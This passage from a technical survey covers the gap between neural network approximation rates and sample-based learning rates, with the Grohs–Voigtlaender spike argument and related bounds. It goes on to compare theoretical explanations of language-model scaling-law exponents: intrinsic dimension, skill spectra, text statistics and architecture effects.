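In all these examples, the learning rate improves with the approximation rate. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved that this can fail when the only assumption is that networks approximate the target well. Their target class comes from an approximation space for ReLU networks. A simple version of the class contains every function f on the unit cube that, for every m, some network with m nonzero weights approximates to within m^(-α) in the uniform norm. These networks have weights of size at most 1 and a fixed limit on the number of layers.

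An algorithm may choose n points, receive the exact values of f there, and compute for as long as it likes. Let ν again be half the number of weight layers, rounded down. With at least two hidden layers, the best possible exponent for the worst uniform error is exactly

(1/d) · α/(α + ν).

This exponent is below 1/d however large α is, and it is zero if the number of layers is unlimited. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the best exponent in the mean-square norm is at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which is close to 1/2 for large α. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) proves that it is at most 1/2 + (1/d)·α/(α + ν). Randomised algorithms cannot improve the exponent in the uniform norm, and both mean-square bounds also hold for them.

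For ten inputs, three hidden layers and α = 10, the bounds are:

| Budget | Norm | Exponent | Growth to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | uniform | 10 | × 1.07 |
| Samples | uniform | 0.083 | × 4,096 |
| Samples | mean-square | between 0.45 and 0.58 | × 3.3 to × 4.6 |

Polynomials have no such gap. If polynomials with m coefficients approximate all functions in a smoothness class at the rate m^(-r/d), then n exact samples are enough to recover them at the rate n^(-r/d). In the class of Grohs and Voigtlaender, b bits can encode each function with an error that decays in b with an exponent of at least α, so the class is not too complex to store. But an encoder can examine the whole function, while a sample reveals its value at only one point.

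### Spikes between the samples

The gap arises because small networks can produce sharp local spikes that the samples miss. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner give a short proof:

1. Choose a centre at random in the cube. With probability at least 1/2, the small cube of side n^(-1/d)/2 around it contains none of the n sample points.
2. Place a spike inside this small cube, and let the function be zero everywhere else.
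3. The spike and its negative both have the value zero at every sample point. The algorithm returns the same function for both, so for one of them its error is at least the norm of the spike.
4. In the uniform norm, this is the spike's height. In the mean-square norm, it is about the height divided by √n, because the spike occupies a fraction of about 1/n of the cube.

We still need to find how high the spike can be. With weights of size at most 1, a network with m weights can have a slope of order m^ν. A spike of height h in a cube of side n^(-1/d) has a slope of about h·n^(1/d). For the spike to belong to the target class, its height must also be at most about m^(-α), so that the zero function is close enough whenever the budget is smaller than m. Both conditions hold if h is of order n^(-(1/d)·α/(α+ν)), which gives the upper bounds on the exponent in both norms. More layers or larger weights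 allow higher spikes and make the uniform exponent worse.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives lower bounds, with explicit constants, on the number of samples needed to learn a function. The target functions are ReLU networks, so a large enough network can represent them with no approximation error. In one example, the targets are all networks with 15 inputs, six hidden layers of width 45 and weights between −2 and 2. Each has 11,116 parameters, but an algorithm that guarantees a uniform error of 1/1,024 for all of them needs at least about 10^160 samples, even if it can choose each point after seeing the previous values.

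They also trained a network on 1,000 samples of the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

In the mean-square norm, polynomially many samples in d are enough for such targets, but finding the network may still take too long. Berner and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sitan Chen and coauthors showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size to a small squared error when the inputs are Gaussian.

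### How much does the gap matter?

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable for problems that require high uniform accuracy, at least if we know only that networks approximate the target well. This condition matters because their bounds concern the worst function in the class. A physical quantity that varies smoothly has no isolated spikes, and a method that uses this knowledge can learn it faster.

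With noisy data and errors in the mean-square norm, the gap largely disappears. Noise alone limits the learning exponent to 1/2, and the balance with p = α gives the exponent α/(2α + 1), up to logarithms. For α = 10 the exponent is 0.476, so a fast approximation rate brings the learning rate close to its limit. The gap matters most when the samples are exact and we want many correct digits, as in scientific computing, or when a large error at even one input is unacceptable.

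Limiting the size of the weights only partly restores the link between approximation and learning from data. With a fixed number of layers, it keeps the uniform exponent above zero but cannot raise it above 1/d. *Statistical Learning Theory for Neural Operators* (2024) needs bounded weights because it uses metric entropy to estimate how much data is required. For ReLU networks, the VC bound gives a guarantee in the mean-square norm even without a weight limit. But with an activation such as EUAF, a network of fixed size and unlimited weights can fit any data arbitrarily closely, so some limit on weights or precision is essential.

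Excluding high, narrow spikes from the target class is a more effective remedy. If the target has r bounded derivatives, a spike that fits between n samples can have height at most of order n^(-r/d), the same order as the approximation rate. Barron's condition also limits spikes, because narrowing a spike raises its frequencies in proportion. Under that condition, the height can be at most of order n^(-1/d).

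Voigtlaender (2022) proved in *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* that n exact samples of a Barron function are enough for an error of order n^(-1/2 − 1/d) in the mean-square norm, up to logarithms. This matches the exponent from metric entropy. The reconstruction method uses compressed sensing to find a few waves that approximate the target locally. Any linear reconstruction suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and so does every method when the error is measured in the uniform norm, where the exponent is only 1/d. Voigtlaender did not study how the constants depend on d, so the fast rate may begin only at very large n.

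### Tests on smooth functions

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on exact samples of functions with one to eight inputs to see what ordinary training achieves. Most experiments used at most about 1,000 samples. For comparison, they fitted polynomials by compressed sensing, which favours solutions with only a few large coefficients.

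On very smooth functions, the networks typically got no more than four correct digits, while the polynomials reliably reached six or seven. Approximation error does not explain the difference, because the networks could have represented those polynomials closely. A poor fit to the data does not explain it either, because networks with training errors close to the limits of double precision still had much larger errors at other inputs. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) point out in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* that earlier work proved that networks with more parameters than data points can have an almost minimal training error without reaching the optimal learning rate.

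Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable architecture and training procedure can match the polynomial method's guarantee with the same number of samples. This network imitates polynomials, so like them it does poorly on functions with jumps. Standard networks gave usable approximations to such functions where the polynomial method failed, although their accuracy was low and fell as the number of input variables grew. For a smooth target and exact data, these tests favour the polynomial method, although both classes have excellent approximation rates. The tests cover only one type of network, and other activations or training methods may do better.

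### Rates that gradient descent attains

Most theorems about how fast a network's error falls as the sample grows assume that we can find the weights that best fit the data. This is generally impossible because the training error depends on the weights in a complicated way. Kohler and colleagues instead bound all three parts of the error for networks trained by gradient descent. For targets with smoothness r and d-dimensional inputs, the squared error after training on n samples is of order n^(-2r/(2r+d)), up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the surface's dimension instead of d.

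The procedure differs from ordinary training in several ways:

- Before training, it randomly removes connections so that each neuron after the first hidden layer keeps only a fixed number of inputs.
- It draws the weights of the first layer from a wide interval and those between hidden layers from a narrower one, and it sets the output weights to zero.
- It halves the step size until the training error falls by enough or the step is very small. No step exceeds 1/n.
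- It stops once the step sizes add up to at least 1.

The network has many more parameters than data points, but the special initialisation and limited training keep it from overfitting. An important part of the proof compares the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves optimal rates for deep networks through a related comparison with the *neural tangent kernel*. In a very wide network, training can change each weight so little that the output stays almost linear in the weights and the network behaves like a kernel method.

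These theorems show that gradient descent can attain optimal rates, but because they rely on comparing the network with a kernel method, they cannot show that networks outperform kernels. Kernel methods are linear, so by Barron's lower bound, their worst error on Barron's class after n data points is at least of order n^(-1/d), where d is the number of inputs, even without noise. For the best-fitting shallow network and noisy data, the balance gives an error of order n^(-1/4), up to logarithms. With ten inputs, halving the error takes at least 1,024 times as much data at the kernel rate and 16 times as much at the network rate.

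Training can attain the faster rate on the whole class only if it adapts the neurons to the target. *Mean-field theory*, which describes the neurons of a very wide network as a distribution that moves during training, allows for this adaptation. But Kohler and colleagues note that both this theory and the neural tangent kernel describe limiting cases, often only for shallow networks.

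## Do approximation rates explain measured scaling laws?

A *neural scaling law* is a power law that describes how the measured test loss of trained networks falls with their size, their training data or their *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Language models predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known law in 2022 to models from a family called Chinchilla. For m parameters and n training tokens, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote it as

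loss = 1.69 + 406.4/m^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the *irreducible loss*, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term looks like a squared approximation error, and the third looks like an estimation error.

An approximation rate describes the best network of each size for a whole class of targets, whereas a scaling law describes the networks that training produced for one target and one distribution of inputs. A measured exponent therefore cannot contradict an approximation theorem. If it is lower than the theorem's exponent, training may have missed the best network. If it is higher, natural text may be easier to approximate than the worst target in the class. Explaining the exponent requires further assumptions about the data and about training.

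### From cells to an exponent

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed such assumptions:

1. The network maps its inputs to a smooth surface with a low *intrinsic dimension* d. It divides the surface into about m cells and uses a separate linear function on each.
2. By the earlier grid argument, the error for a target with two bounded derivatives is of the order of the squared side of a cell, or m^(-2/d).
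3. The squared error is of order m^(-4/d). For small errors, the reducible part of a language model's loss is also quadratic in the error, so it has the same exponent.

Step 1 is a conjecture about trained networks. A deep ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that it cannot adjust them all independently. The very deep networks that store long codes in their weights would reach an exponent of 8/d on the same targets, so 4/d is not the best possible. The exponent can also exceed 4/d when a target has a simple structure that makes it easier to approximate than its dimension suggests.

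*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. With n training points, the one nearest to a new input is typically at a distance of order n^(-1/d). A large model that fits all the points and is close to linear between them then has a loss of order n^(-4/d).

Both formulas assume that the other resource is plentiful. If we fix the data and widen the network, the loss approaches its limit with exponent 1 in the width, regardless of the data, so we cannot infer d from an exponent of 1. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) have exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. The data exponent implies a dimension of at least 7.4, but this does not test the formula, because the dimension was computed from the exponent.

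### Tests of the formula

A proper test measures d separately, as Sharma and Kaplan did using the activations in a network's last hidden layer. For each activation vector, they found the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^(-d) of the points, so the distribution of the ratio of the two distances determines d.

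They used random networks with 2 to 19 active inputs as targets and trained other networks to imitate them, with unlimited data. The exponents for model size were close to 4/d. When they replaced the squared error with the pth power of the error, the exponent became about 2p/d, as the argument predicts. They also used the sum of a three-input target and a six-input target. The exponent matched the six-input part alone, although the measured dimension was about that of both parts together. The formula works well for this type of data, but the trained networks had only two to four layers, so the experiment could not show whether training would find the faster rates of very deep networks.

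The formula also fitted small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. But Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" for standard image datasets in general.

For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size in 2020. If the exponent equals 4/d, d should be about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This is compatible with 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but not with the equality they had hoped to find. When they used all the activations from a single passage of text, they measured only about 7. They also warn that the method is reliable only up to about d = 20 and usually underestimates larger dimensions.

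### Later exponents

The exponent of 0.076 is now mainly of historical interest. Kaplan's formula has no term for irreducible loss, and this omission greatly changes the fitted exponent. In the Chinchilla formula with unlimited data, the loss falls from 2.46 at 10^8 parameters to 2.04 at 10^9. A power law fitted to these two values without a constant term has exponent 0.08, although the reducible part of the loss falls with exponent 0.34.

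Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, quote a data exponent of 0.37 from the corrected fit, compared with the original 0.28.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the slope of the loss at each point, which the irreducible loss does not affect because it is a constant. It uses 404 training runs from an earlier project, Farseer, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The slope shrinks roughly like m^(-1.3) in the number of parameters m and like n^(-1.3) in the number of tokens n, so both exponents of the loss are about 0.3.

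| Source of the exponent | Exponent for model size | Implied dimension 4/exponent | Growth in parameters to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 53 | × 9,100 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 12 | × 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | about 0.3 | 13 | × 10 |
| Liu and Gore, 2026 | 1/3, from theory | 12 | × 8 |

In the first row the term is the whole loss, and in the others it is only the part that depends on model size.

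Videau and colleagues also found that parameters help more when there is more data, which a sum of separate terms cannot express. They therefore raise the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power k. For runs larger than those used in the fit, this reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own 134-run grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer. Classical theory also suggests an interaction, because the estimation error is of order m/n. But that term grows with m, whereas the fitted loss always falls as the model grows.

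### How large is the dimension of text?

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) measured a dimension of about 16 to 20 for the Pile, a large text collection, depending on the size of the model that supplied the activations. The formula 4/d then gives a predicted exponent between 0.2 and 0.26, which is much closer to current fits than the 2020 comparison was.

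However, Havrilla and Liao use a different formula. Assuming only that the target has bounded slope, they prove that transformers have a squared error of order m^(-2/d) in model size m and, up to logarithms, n^(-2/(2+d)) in data size n. When they trained models with 125 million parameters on three datasets, the measured data exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. This test is less demanding than it seems, because 2/(2+d) rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 as d falls from 18 to 12. They also fitted the whole loss, including its irreducible part. The agreement is worse for model size, where a measured dimension of 15.6 for a public imitation of GPT-2's training text gives a predicted exponent of 0.13, compared with a measured 0.076.

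The measurements are uncertain. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions from 5 to 38 for models of various sizes, so 4/d ranges from 0.8 to 0.11. Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's activations. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the exponents for model size and for data imply different degrees of smoothness for the same target. Since neither d nor the smoothness is well known, a rough match with the exponents of language models is weak evidence for the geometric explanation.

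### Spectra and skills

The same power laws can arise without any cells. Suppose the target is a sum of orthonormal features, and the kth feature contributes k^(-(1+a)) to its squared norm. A model that captures only the first m features has a squared error of

(m + 1)^(-(1+a)) + (m + 2)^(-(1+a)) + … ≈ m^(-a)/a.

The exponent now comes from the *spectrum*, the list of these contributions. Bahri and colleagues show that this explanation overlaps with the geometric one. On a d-dimensional surface, the kth eigenvalue of a kernel with t continuous derivatives is at most of order k^(-1−t/d). If it is exactly of that order, then a = t/d, so the exponent again depends on the dimension.

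Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same sum to skills. They suppose that a network learns discrete skills in order of frequency, and that the kth skill has frequency proportional to k^(-(1+a)). A network with room for m skills then has a loss of order m^(-a) from the skills it lacks. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the loss averaged over many skills falls smoothly. They used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found frequencies that match the measured exponent.

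Such frequency distributions also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that when the program AlphaZero plays Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions follow a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a scaling law in network width from token frequencies alone. The model predicts each token from the previous one, and its measured curves on two text collections closely match the theory.

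The skills and geometry theories predict the same relation between the exponents for model size and data, so comparing those exponents does not distinguish the theories. In the skills theory, if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, n tokens are enough for about n^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the loss is of order n^(-a/(1+a)). Havrilla and Liao's formulas give the same relation, with a = 2/d. For a = 0.34, both theories predict a data exponent of 0.25. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which the two exponents are equal. This variant agrees better with published results, including the later ones of Videau and colleagues.

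### Predictions from text statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of the text:

1. The correlation between tokens at distance s falls like s^(-β). With n training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order n^(-1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of order n^(1/(2β)).
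2. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous s tokens, approaches its limit like s^(-γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this distance, its reducible loss is of order n^(-γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles the prediction is 0.141. Both predictions agree with the measured learning curves without using any parameters fitted to them. This is a stricter test than inferring a dimension from an exponent, although estimating γ required trained models. The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and it is unknown whether the argument holds at the scale of current models.

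Liu and Gore think that the exponents of large language models do not depend on the details of the data. In their theory, the loss falls like 1/w, where w is the width, because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The loss also falls like 1/L, where L is the depth, because the layers make similar corrections and average out one another's errors. The number of parameters m is about 12w²L, so with the best balance of width and depth, both grow like m^(1/3) and the loss falls like m^(-1/3). They attribute the exponent for training time, also 1/3, to the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. If the layers do mainly average errors, language models make little use of the composition that gives deep networks their advantage in approximation theorems.

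Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models from the Pythia family and obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their evidence on width and depth is weaker, partly because the family covers a limited range of sizes.

Scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks whose correlations contain no power laws and still found scaling laws. They also trained on progressively simplified language and found that the exponents changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed exponent in all regimes.

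We could test these theories against each other by changing the frequencies of skills while keeping the intrinsic dimension the same, or the reverse. In a related experiment with images, Bahri and colleagues found that merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones did not visibly change the data exponent, but adding noise to the images of CIFAR-10 did. This suggests that the distribution of inputs matters more than the labels, as the geometric theory assumes. For text, Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent exponents describe early training and 1/3 describes later training. If so, the exponent for TinyStories should rise from 0.185 towards 1/3 with enough further training, once we subtract the irreducible loss. This test has to keep the training setup fixed, since Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15 on the same stories.

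### Does architecture change the exponent?

Sharma and Kaplan expected the architecture to affect the exponent only through d. They cite the 2020 finding that LSTMs and transformers scale similarly over a large range of sizes, differing only by a constant factor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to past results, also found that changes in the exponents had contributed little to progress.

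Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly by training both architectures on the same text with the same tokenizer. They tuned the learning rates separately and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. For the best loss at each level of compute, they found:

| Architecture | Compute exponent | Growth in compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 | × 31,000 |
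| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | × 2,400 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | × 1,700 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, the changes to transformers since 2017 mostly improved the constant. Switching the optimiser from Adam to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also hardly affected the exponent.

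This is the best evidence here that architecture can change an exponent, but the largest model had only 29 million parameters. The LSTM's gradients also reached back only 32 tokens, which may have made it harder to learn long dependencies. Extrapolation is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction changes the estimate to 485 or 35,860 times.

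Exponents from different studies are a poor basis for comparing architectures. The Chinchilla models, which used other data and another tokenizer, have a compute exponent of 0.154. This differs more from the exponent of Gundlach and colleagues' transformer than that exponent does from the LSTM's. The exponent also depends on how we divide compute between parameters (m) and data (n). Compute is about 6mn, and the Chinchilla formula gives 0.154 only if we choose m and n optimally. If we scale the same architecture by Kaplan's earlier recommendation, n grows like compute^0.27, so the data term falls with exponent 0.28 × 0.27, or about 0.076, and eventually dominates.

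Newer recurrent networks do not seem to share the LSTM's disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. The results also suggest that performance depends on model size in the same way for both architectures when each uses its compute optimally.

Differences may be larger between networks that learn their features and methods that keep them fixed. Approximation theory predicts such a gap for some target classes, including Barron's class, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to have the same exponents on text and differ only in their constants, but they expect much worse exponents for kernels and shallow networks.
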